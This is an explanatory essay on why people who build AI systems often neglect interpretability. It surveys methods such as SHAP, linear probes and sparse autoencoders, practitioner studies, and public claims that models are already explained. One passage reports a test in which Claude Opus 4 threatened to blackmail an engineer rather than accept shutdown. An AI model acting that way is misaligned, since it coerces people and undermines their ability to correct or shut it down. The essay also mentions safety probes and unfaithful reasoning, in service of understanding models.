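# Why people who build AI systems often neglect interpretability

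## Interpretability and the people who build AI systems

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its outputs. Most of this work concerns neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots and image recognition, because their abilities come from a training process that developers design, not from rules written by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result.

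An engineer who understood how an AI model works could predict some of its failures before customers encounter them, or check that it reached a right answer for a sound reason. Builders, meaning anyone whose job is to train AI models or make products from them, are best placed to benefit from this understanding, yet they often leave interpretability to the researchers who specialise in it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a large and growing field that many people see as having little effect on how anyone trains models, deploys them or writes policy about them.

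### Why readable numbers do not explain a model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A sentence or an image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new list on. The numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input are its activations. Anyone with the model's file can print every weight and every activation. But a large model has billions of these numbers, and no labels show which ones stand for French grammar or a customer's overdue debt.

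The natural first step in explaining a network is to find out what each neuron, a unit that computes one activation, responds to. Researchers tried this for years with disappointing results because, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, a single neuron often responds to several kinds of thing. Attention heads, which carry information from one word to another in a language model, have the same problem, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

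One proposed reason is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active. For example, the activations of two neurons together give a point on a plane. Only two directions on a plane can be at right angles, but three features can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The network can tell which feature is active as long as only one is active at a time. Each neuron then responds to at least two of the features, so an engineer who studied the neurons one by one would find them confusing, even though the three directions are distinct. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

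Another difficulty is that the network may have learned a method no person would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a Fourier transform, which researchers worked out only in retrospect. Image models have recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The fish classifier would do well on a test set full of anglers' photographs, and a builder could not tell from that result that it might fail on a fish in a tank.

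### The main methods

The word "interpretable" has no agreed technical meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two uses of the word. One is transparency, which concerns how the model works. The other is explanation after the fact, which can give useful information about an output without showing the mechanism. Two builders who both call their models explainable may be making quite different claims.

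The oldest approach is to avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short decision tree. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person given the inputs and the model's parameters could work through every calculation in reasonable time. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has given interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about the borrower into a probability. An interpretable model is its own explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, notes that people who use only such models therefore never have to check a separate explanation against the model.

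Simplicity depends on size, though. Lipton argues that a very deep tree, or a linear model with very many inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether old age is also an input.

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a model's output, without changing the model. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages over the possible orders. Both belong to explainable AI (XAI), a set of methods, mostly older than large language models, that give people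 reasons for a model's output.

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk that a borrower will default, and the base risk, the average prediction before the model knows anything about the applicant, is 0.20. For one applicant, attribution gives income a contribution of −0.05, debt +0.12 and missed payments +0.08. The contributions add up to the prediction:

0.20 − 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.35

A loan officer can now tell the applicant that debt raised the score most, but cannot promise that clearing the debt would lower the risk to 0.23. Debt and missed payments may matter mainly in combination, in which case the method has split a joint effect between them, and the arithmetic does not show this. The contributions can also misrepresent how the model decides. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a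 model to decide on a sensitive attribute such as race and manipulated SHAP into attributing its decisions to a more innocuous one such as age.

LIME and SHAP can work as black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods use the model's weights or activations. Mechanistic interpretability uses white-box methods to try to work out the computation inside a neural network.

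The simplest white-box tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that detects whether some piece of information is present in the activations. To make one, researchers collect labelled examples, run them through the model, save the activations at one layer and fit the classifier to them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind to detect prompts asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights and b a constant. With h = (2, −1), w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.2:

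(0.5 × 2) + (1 × −1) + 0.2 = 0.2

The score is above zero, so the probe flags the input. A real h has far more than two entries, and the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages the scores over all the tokens, or word pieces, in a prompt. They then map the average to a number between 0 and 1 and compare it with a threshold. A score of 0.2 becomes about 0.55, which a threshold of 0.5 would flag and a threshold of 0.6 would let through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The probe adds little computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

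A probe finds correlations, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that a successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information the probe detects. To establish that, researchers have to intervene on the activations and see what changes. A probe is also limited to finding what somebody thought to look for and could label.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels. An SAE is a two-layer network that turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, then reproduces the activations from that list. Training pushes most of the numbers to zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each number that stays active corresponds to one clear feature, which would undo superposition. They collect the inputs that activate each number most strongly and propose a meaning for it. This takes a lot of compute because each layer needs its own SAE, typically with more parameters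 than the layer it describes, and the reproduction is never perfect. The features an SAE finds also depend on the text used to train it. SAEs trained on a model's general pretraining text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one.

Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. In the probe example, subtracting 0.4 times w from h moves the activations from (2, −1) to (1.8, −1.4), and the probe's score falls from 0.2 to −0.3. The lower score doesn't show that the model now behaves differently, because if the probe had picked up only a correlation, the score would still fall but the output might not change at all.

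Researchers can also study language models without mathematics by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. This is a black-box method because the written reasoning is text that the model produces. Its value depends on faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Even a clear chain of thought can be unfaithful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also worries that as models grow more capable, they may do more of their work without writing it down.

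### What different builders can inspect

A builder's choice among these methods depends heavily on where they work. Staff who train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have access to the weights, activations and unedited chain of thought. Google has used this access to run probes, informed by the work of Kramár and colleagues, on the versions of Gemini that the public uses. Lindsey's team uses white-box methods to investigate why Claude models have misbehaved. Orgad and colleagues note that using these methods also requires a deep understanding of a model's internals and knowledge of specialised software.

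Other teams train smaller models for one company's use, such as a bank's model for predicting loan defaults or a factory's fault detector. They can inspect everything about a model they trained themselves, and they can choose an interpretable one from the start, which is barely possible for someone building a chatbot. Some companies instead adapt an open-weight language model, whose weights are published, and run it on their own machines. They too can read activations, and with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, they get the raw chain of thought. But Khatri (2026) observes in *Undercurrent* that existing software for reading activations suits offline research and does not run inside the programs that serve live customers. Khatri, who works at Wrynx, offers an open-source library to fill this gap. It lets a probe stop a response before the next token appears.

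Developers who reach a model only through an API, which lets their programs send text to another company's model and get text back, see much less. OpenAI bills them for the reasoning tokens its models generate but does not return the text, though developers could request a summary, according to *Reasoning models*, an OpenAI guide from earlier in 2026. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for Claude, describes a similar arrangement. A different model writes the summary, newer models include it only if the developer requests it, and no setting returns the original reasoning. On several Claude models, a developer who tries to get the reasoning in the answer itself may receive a refusal.

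Even simpler signals can be missing, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token and are a rough guide to its confidence. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting them unless they set reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra does not have. Without such signals, developers can only experiment, for example by changing one fact in a loan application, sending it again and comparing the answers, which is the crudest form of feature attribution.

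None of this is inherent in API access. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks other companies that offer gpt-oss through one common type of API to return the raw reasoning by default, but OpenAI withholds this feature from the models it hosts itself. The table shows which methods are available to whom.

| Method | Staff who train frontier models | Teams with their own smaller model | Developers using a closed model's API |
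|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | No, for a large neural network | Yes, where a simple model does the job | No |
| Feature attribution | Yes | Yes | Only by changing inputs and comparing outputs |
| Linear probe or steering | Yes | Yes, for a neural network | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Yes, at a cost | No |
| Chain of thought | Raw text | Raw text, if the model writes any | At most a summary, from OpenAI and Anthropic |

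### Four explanations for the neglect

Builders may neglect interpretability because they assume somebody has already solved it. A SHAP chart or a model's own account of its reasoning looks like an explanation, so they accept it as one. If so, we would expect them to trust explanations they have not checked. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of practitioners, reports repeated misreading and over-trust of such tools.

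They may instead think that modern models cannot be explained. People who believe this would probably say so when asked, and change their minds when they see a method work. This belief is stronger than doubt about any one research programme. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), for example, reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, but they kept doing interpretability with nearer-term goals.

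A third possibility is that builders do not need interpretability. They may solve their problems well enough by testing a model and adjusting its prompt or training data, without anyone knowing why the model does what it does. On this view, builders should use an interpretability method only when it beats a baseline, the simplest existing method for the same job.

Another possibility is that builders would use interpretability if they had the access and the time, or if an employer or regulator gave them a reason. If so, use should be higher among teams that hold their own model weights than among API developers. It should also be higher where the methods take less time or money, and where a law requires reasons for a decision.

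Some of these predictions overlap. An API developer who never trains a probe fits the last two accounts equally well, so builders who have full access and still don't use interpretability methods are more informative cases. The resources a method requires also make the accounts harder to separate, because a more demanding method has to deliver more to be worth using. One test is to reduce those resources without making the method any better than the baseline. If the resources required were holding builders back, more of them should adopt it, but if they had no need for it, adoption should change little. One engineer can also fit both of the first two accounts, though they look like opposites, by trusting a SHAP chart for the credit model while regarding the company's chatbot as beyond explanation.

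## How much builders use interpretability

How much builders use interpretability depends largely on the kind of model they work with. Interviews published in 2020 and 2021 found data scientists using feature attribution to check models they had trained themselves. In two studies from 2025, teams building products on language models relied on human judgement and tests of the output. Neither study reports them using a method that looks inside the model. Researchers recruited most participants in these studies through contacts, events and mailing lists, so the results show what some builders do, but not what share of all builders do it.

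### People who already use explanation methods

In *Position*, Michal Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability research produces too many methods and too few clear goals. To support this, they asked 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved trying to explain a model. Nine had used only interpretable models. The other 34 had used XAI methods, which in this survey include mechanistic interpretability. The main results concern those 34.

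Twenty-four of the 34 had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. Four had used mechanistic interpretability. The table shows how the 34 chose and checked their methods, and what went wrong. They could give more than one answer to each question.

| Question | Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 53% |
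| | Popular | 47% |
| | Rigorous research and testing behind it | 29% |
| How did you check the explanations? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44% |
| | Ran sanity checks | 38% |
| | Used a quantitative metric | 35% |
| | Ran a user study | 12% |
| | Did not check | 24% |
| What difficulties did you have? | Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality | 44% |
| | Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44% |
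| | Fitting the method into existing work | 38% |
| | Finding enough computing power or data | 29% |
| | Setting the method's parameters | 26% |
| | Knowing which method to choose | 24% |

Eight people had not checked their explanations, and five of them expected the explanations to be correct because they matched their existing beliefs. This is a poor way to debug a model, since builders want explanations partly to find out where the model departs from their expectations. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge, the most common check, has a milder version of the same weakness, because if a model has learned something wrong, a correct explanation of it will look wrong to an expert.

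Even so, most respondents were satisfied. Fifteen said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said moderately, and one said not at all. These answers fit poorly with the paper's opening claim that explanations rarely influence real work. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that people get these benefits through informal use, which is hard to repeat or pass on. They also acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

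The nine people who had used only interpretable models were happier still. Seven said the model had helped significantly and two said moderately. None used a quantitative metric to check their explanations, though they had less need to with an interpretable model. But nine people are too few for a firm comparison, and they may have had problems that a simple model could solve.

The survey cannot show how many builders use explanation methods, because everyone in the main group had already used one. Only six of the 34 worked in industry, while 24 worked in academia. This may be why only three gave regulatory compliance as a goal, while 18 gave debugging or improving a model. Data scientists at a bank, for example, might answer very differently.

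People who use models without building them also worry about whether explanations are right. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 doctors and policy researchers who regularly worked with methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-four disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood the workings of any other method. Most still valued seeing which features pushed a prediction up or down.

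### What researchers publish

Moshkovitz and colleagues also collected 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. In 77% of the papers, the main contribution was a new method. While 76% claimed to show some concrete benefit, such as finding a fault in a model or improving its performance, only 11% reported a user study, so builders who read these papers will find little evidence from people who tried to use the methods.

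These percentages are rough. The team answered 25 of the questions by hand and agreed with Gemini on 88% of them. A 12% error rate would leave the 77% figure well above half, but it could greatly change a figure as small as 11%. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

The topics of the papers differ from the methods the survey's respondents used. Feature attribution was the main subject of 18% of the papers, but 71% of the respondents had used it. Mechanistic interpretability was the main subject of 19% of the papers, and 12% of the respondents had used it. The age of feature attribution methods may explain some of the difference. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017, so people have had years to write software and tutorials for them, and the respondents chose methods mainly because they were easy to implement or popular.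 If builders generally choose this way, a better method could go unused for years because nobody has made it easy to use.

### Interviews at companies before the chatbot boom

Before chatbots became common products, builders were the main audience for explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 30 of them described how their organisations had used explanations. Machine-learning engineers and researchers were the most common users, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. They mostly used feature attribution to check whether a model made sense before it went into service. For example, the engineers behind one smile detector checked which parts of an image it relied on.

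Organisations rarely showed these explanations to customers because the explanations often contradicted what domain experts believed, took too long to compute while a customer waited, or risked revealing private data. Within organisations, executives sometimes pushed for explainability to satisfy the company's AI principles, and it became a formality. Some interviewees had studied methods for explaining a whole model, but none had deployed one; the explanations they used covered single predictions.

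The other group was about 20 data scientists, in technology and finance, whose teams used no explainability tools. They struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs. They wanted to know which input variables they could drop, and one wondered whether five might do as well as 60. Some also wanted to know how changes in incoming data would affect a deployed model. They thought explanations could help with all of this, which suggests that their teams did not neglect explainability for lack of problems to solve. But the interviewers asked them directly whether explainability would help, and people can easily say yes to that question when they have never had to use the tools.

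For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, most of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers. These practitioners began working on interpretability before they had a model. A data scientist in finance would go through the available data with business staff and ask which facts about a customer ought to matter. At some banks, builders and compliance staff wrote a document justifying each input.

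Once they had a model, the builders ran it on cases where they knew what it should do, looked for strange cases, ranked the inputs by importance and compared the model with earlier versions. Many had tried LIME and SHAP but felt uneasy about them. One found that LIME gave very different results depending on the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. He found SHAP more consistent but was not sure it was good enough. Most wanted better tools for neural networks, such as tools for finding the root cause of an error.

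Hong and colleagues describe interpretability largely as a group activity, in which people talk through a model's behaviour until those who build it and those who must approve or use it trust it. A count of SHAP users would miss much of this work. However, the researchers had invited people who had experience with interpretability or needed to explain their models' results to others, so the participants were likely to care about it already.

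In *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) report on 17 interviews with less visible builders, mostly at start-ups and small companies but also at a city's analytics office. Few of these organisations had invested in interpretability tools, and those that had found only limited success. A pet-care company found that LIME did not help the people using its product. A consultancy showed customers Shapley values, the scores behind SHAP, to win their trust, but found that the customers did not know how to read them.

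Several interviewees accepted a black-box model as long as they could try inputs and look at the outputs. One shopping company had trained its recommendation model to get more clicks, and the model began recommending blurry pictures and other odd content. In response, the team tested inputs and outputs more strictly. Others accepted a black box because they thought it could do little harm. A health start-up saw no need for explanations because its model only supported a human making the diagnosis. Hopkins and Booth are wary of this argument, since people tend to defer to a model's prediction even when they would have done better alone.

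Hopkins and Booth noticed that their interviewees were more satisfied with this kind of testing than those in the study by Hong and colleagues. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference, because only Hong's study selected for an interest in interpretability. The stakes also differed, since Hong's interviewees included people building models for intensive care and business loans, where a doctor or a refused customer will ask for a reason. Even Hopkins and Booth may overstate how much attention the average small company gives interpretability. Several companies declined to take part, saying they did not do machine learning, although they advertised that they did.

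### Influence on research and use by engineers

By 2023 some interpretability researchers were themselves complaining about the gap between research and use. Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, argued in a series of posts that engineers made little use of interpretability tools when working on real alignment problems, meaning problems in getting AI systems to do what people intend. He told Daniel Filan in an interview that year that the tools could sometimes help to diagnose and debug a model, but that this was "the exception a bit more than the rule". He thought most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and he wanted more of it to aim at engineering uses, partly because success or failure there would show whether the field was making progress.

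A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to the posts that a lack of useful tools today need not be alarming. A research group with a clear plan should be able to use it to explain why the tools come later. The researcher worried more about groups working from a rough intuition, since it is hard to tell whether they are on course, though even that might be a reasonable bet. The researcher also argued that if interpretability includes finding out what a model does by any means, such as talking to it, then it is probably both useful and widely used. On that definition, the start-ups that tested inputs and outputs would count as users of interpretability, and the gap in use would be limited to methods that look inside a model.

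Casper's claim was a judgement from inside the field. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the field's influence on language-processing research. They built a network of 185,384 papers from two leading conferences and the papers linked to them by citations. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis.

Other researchers often cited work on interpretability and analysis. A randomly chosen 2023 paper in the area had a 57% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same year. Most of the citations came from outside the area. In the survey, 60% of respondents who did not work in the area said it gave them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no effect on their work.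 Most thought that without it, progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible.

Interpretability research has more influence than critics of the field tend to assume, but its influence weakens as the work gets closer to building models. Respondents rated interpretability least important for engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant, while 72% called it very important for work on bias. Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the area, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Respondents who did not find interpretability useful often said that a good model needed only scale and performance. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they had read more of the field's less famous papers.

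Mosbach and colleagues also asked a different question from Casper. He was talking about engineers using interpretability tools, while they asked whether researchers use ideas from interpretability. They define interpretability to include any research into how models behave, even if it doesn't involve examining activations. Only one of their 138 respondents had a non-research job in industry. The study shows that people who invent methods use ideas from interpretability, but it doesn't show whether people who ship products do.

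Interpretability research may reach builders indirectly. Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from outside the field that drew heavily on its ten most-cited papers, and over a third of the 456 proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias. An engineer who adopts one of these methods benefits from interpretability research without using an interpretability tool, and might sincerely say that the field had never been useful.

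### How teams test products built on language models

The 2025 studies of language-model products examined how teams test their systems and what they find difficult. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people between February and May 2025. They included designers and marketing staff as well as engineers, and most built on another company's model through an API.

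Interview participants described ten activities for evaluating a product, none of which involves looking inside the model. Seventeen people collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, 13 ran automated tests and 12 did "vibe checks", which means trying the system to see how it feels. One designer of a writing assistant kept a huge spreadsheet of prompts and scored each result out of ten on how much it sounded like the character she had in mind. Another participant rejected using one language model to grade another because the grader was a "black box" whose judgements nobody could trace, although the products themselves run on equally opaque models.

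These teams could often see that something was wrong without knowing what to change. van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. The fault might lie in retrieval (the step that finds documents for the model to read), the prompt, or the model. Suppose a company's chatbot gives an employee the wrong holiday allowance. The search may have found last year's policy, the prompt may have asked for an answer so short that it left out an exception, or the model may have misread the right document. The team can catch a retrieval fault by reading what the search returned, and test for a prompt fault by changing the prompt. Studying activations would help mainly when the model misread the document.

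These builders want to know why their systems fail, but the cause is often outside the model. In interviews by Hong and colleagues, one practitioner described the "grueling" work of finding out whether a fault came from the model or from the data system around it. Interpretability research that examines only the neural network will miss many of the faults these builders spend their time on.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. It surveyed 306 practitioners, focusing on 86 systems in use or on trial, and included 20 case studies. Of those who answered a question about how their teams evaluated agents, 74% relied on people to check the results, 52% on a language model and 42% on fixed rules.

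They also asked respondents to rank five kinds of challenge. Of the 29 who answered, 11 put core technical performance first, which includes reliability and speed. One put "transparency and governance" first, a category that includes fairness and responsibility for an agent's decisions as well as interpretability. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing how much product builders worry about interpretability, and it suggests they worry about it very little.

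The ranking is weak evidence of how much builders use interpretability, though. It measures what gives people trouble, and a team that never tries to interpret its model won't report trouble with interpretation. A team might also report a failure as a reliability problem when it cannot fix the failure because nobody knows the cause. With only 29 answers, a few more people could have changed the ranking.

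In 17 of the 20 case studies, teams used closed models, which ruled out white-box methods whatever the engineers thought of them. The other three used open models, but Pan and colleagues explain such choices by cost and by rules against sharing sensitive data, and do not mention a wish to look inside the model. Teams did care about following what their systems were doing, and they kept the system around the model simple enough to follow without explaining the model itself. They preferred prompts written by people, sometimes with a model's help, to prompts optimised automatically, and 68% of the agents took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened.

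Teams that monitor older kinds of machine-learning model seem to feel the lack of interpretability more. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review that leaves out large language models, lists interpreting a detected problem and finding its cause as a prominent challenge that practitioners report. These teams are more likely to have trained the model themselves, so they might be able to use an explanation to decide what to change in the data or training. A team that rents its model can't change either, so it may have less use for an explanation.

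None of these studies measured how often builders discuss interpretability, so the common remark that engineers seldom talk about it is only an impression. A researcher could estimate the frequency by counting mentions in engineers' forums, talks or job advertisements, or by asking a random sample of engineers when the subject last came up at work.

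## The explanation that builders think models can already be explained

An engineer could reasonably think interpretability is already solved, because in one sense people understand language models very well. *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), an essay from the venture capital firm SignalFire, distinguishes how a model is built from what it learns. Researchers know every mathematical operation inside a language model and the procedure for training it, but they cannot fully explain why the trained model behaves as it does. An engineer who has written the code for those operations can truthfully claim to know how the model works, but may not notice that this knowledge does not help them tell a customer why the model turned down a particular loan.

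Salvaggio writes in *The Black Box Myth* (2025) that "we know how LLMs work," and argues that AI companies make their models sound more mysterious than they are. When Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer in a test, for example, Anthropic's testers had written a scenario that left it little choice except blackmail or accepting a shutdown. But Salvaggio grants that nobody can trace how a model's weights came to link one thing with another. Interpretability researchers study this problem, so he does not think their work is finished.

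News of a success in interpretability could also persuade builders that models can already be explained. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) describes a demonstration by Transluce, a research lab, involving a small language model that had answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the strongest activations during this answer were usually associated with dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

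Yudkowsky, who campaigns against building superhuman AI, applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. The engineers who wrote Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, could have explained what every number in it meant and what would happen if they changed one. Nobody can do this for a language model, and a builder who sees only the demonstration could easily believe that researchers can explain more of the model than they can.

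### The claim that recent advances had "resolved" the problem

The clearest public statement of this belief came from investors. In November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden a letter about his executive order on AI, which the signatories feared would hold back open-source models. They wrote that although supporters of AI safety rules often call models black boxes, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", but they did not specify the advancements.

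The firm made the same claim in its *Written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords committee. It also argued that academics need open models because they cannot afford to train their own, and that heavy regulation could let China take the lead in AI. The black-box claim supports these arguments, since governments have less reason to regulate open models if people can already explain them.

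The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter, as did Martin Casado, one of its partners. Other signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; the economist Tyler Cowen; and John Carmack, a programmer whose start-up aims to build artificial general intelligence.

Interpretability researchers objected at once. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known" the claim was false. Carmack later said he "hadn't proofread" the letter, and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado had made the same claim at a Senate forum, and conceded when pressed that it was untrue. Yudkowsky and Soares, who recount these replies, know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the claim with either government.

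The letter is poor evidence of what engineers believe. Carmack, a builder, did not think the problem was solved. He did not care much about it, which fits the view that builders do not need interpretability better than the view that they think they already have it. An engineer could also support the letter without holding the belief. In *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023), an engineer who counts himself among the signatories, defended the letter on the grounds of competition, security and open collaboration, and never mentioned black boxes. People often sign a letter because they agree with its main demand, without checking each sentence.

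The policy did not depend on the claim either. *On AI "Black Boxes"* (Ball, 2024) argues against strict explainability rules from the opposite premise, that people may never be able to fully explain a neural network. An investor who opposes regulation can use whichever premise is convenient, so a lobbying document reveals little about which one the investor believes.

Stephen Casper, who had complained in 2023 that engineers made little use of interpretability tools, thought the researchers were partly to blame. In *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), he argued that Anthropic oversold its interpretability work, and that this seemed to have led to the claim in at least one policy memo that the problem was solved. Commenters disagreed, pointing out that Anthropic's researchers had been open about how much remained to do, and blamed the venture firm. Someone replied that this was true, but that headlines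 such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" still contribute to the misconception.

That headline came from a May 2024 paper, so it cannot have misled anyone who signed a letter in November 2023. Anthropic had promoted earlier work on sparse autoencoders in October 2023, early enough to be a possible source, but nobody has shown that the people who drafted the letter had read it.

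### What the heads of AI companies admit

The people running the leading AI companies have said that explaining models is far from a solved problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a similar admission in 2024, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so in 2025. The Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that the heads of the largest AI companies all agreed that their models were black boxes.

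The researchers who work for them agree. Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told Lawfare that AI is a black box compared with normal software. An engineer can find out why an ordinary program did something by stepping through the code to see which line ran, but a language model has no lines of code that explain its behavior this way.

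These statements are not all about the same thing. In September 2026 Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI, which is more about AI's effects on the world than about how it works. In Geneva in 2024 Altman compared models with people, saying that nobody understands a brain neuron by neuron, yet we can ask a person to explain why they think something. A builder could take this to mean that asking a model to explain itself is good enough, but that depends on whether the model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer.

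Company leaders may also have commercial reasons to talk this way. Salvaggio thinks that mystery helps sell AI, though he accepts that Amodei's statement is accurate about the network's inner workings. The message has spread well beyond the laboratories. IBM's *What is black box AI?*, an explainer that a company's engineers might read when choosing a product, counts large language models among the black boxes. Builders who think that language models are already explained must have missed or disbelieved this message.

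### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Builders can more easily believe this about smaller models, because tools for explaining them are widely available. A team can install SHAP, look at the chart and stop asking how the model decides, without claiming that interpretability has been solved. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports that data scientists did something similar.

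They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a data set on American incomes in 1994. A model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. Eleven people at a large technology company, all with some experience of machine learning, explored the data and the model using explanation charts and answered questions about them. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that gives each input its own curve and adds up their values to make a prediction.

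One of the problems imitated the common practice of replacing missing values with the average. The researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data set. For example, if 300 of the 1,000 people who really are 38 are high earners, and 1,000 high earners of other ages are also recorded as 38, the share of high earners at that age rises from 30% to 65% (1,300 of 2,000). The model learns to associate being 38 with a high income, and the age chart has a spike there. A participant who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

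| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age 38 given to 10% of high earners | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 too old for current predictions | 10 |
| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6. The last two problems in the table were easier to notice because the questions drew attention to them. For example, the researchers asked outright whether the model would work on current data. The first four were the faults a data scientist would hope an explanation tool would expose,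 and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 chances.

Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". But two participants distrusted them. One of them could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores, wanted to go back and check every answer, and began to doubt that it was an interpretability tool. A builder with these doubts might stop using explanations because they explain too little.

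Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. The researchers showed about half of them charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, so they had not completely ignored the charts. But they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and rated the model just as ready for use. Overall, about two-thirds of participants thought the model was ready, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

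But most of those who thought the model was ready relied on intuition from past work, so the charts may not have been what convinced them. One said the performance figures looked good and they would deploy the model "and see if it works". This participant may have felt no need for an explanation, whether or not they trusted it. The choice of tool also mattered, since people using GAM charts answered factual questions about them more accurately than people using SHAP charts.

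Neither part of the 2020 study included people working without an explanation tool. Data scientists might miss planted faults just as often without charts, so the study could not establish that the tools made anyone less careful.

### An experiment with a comparison group

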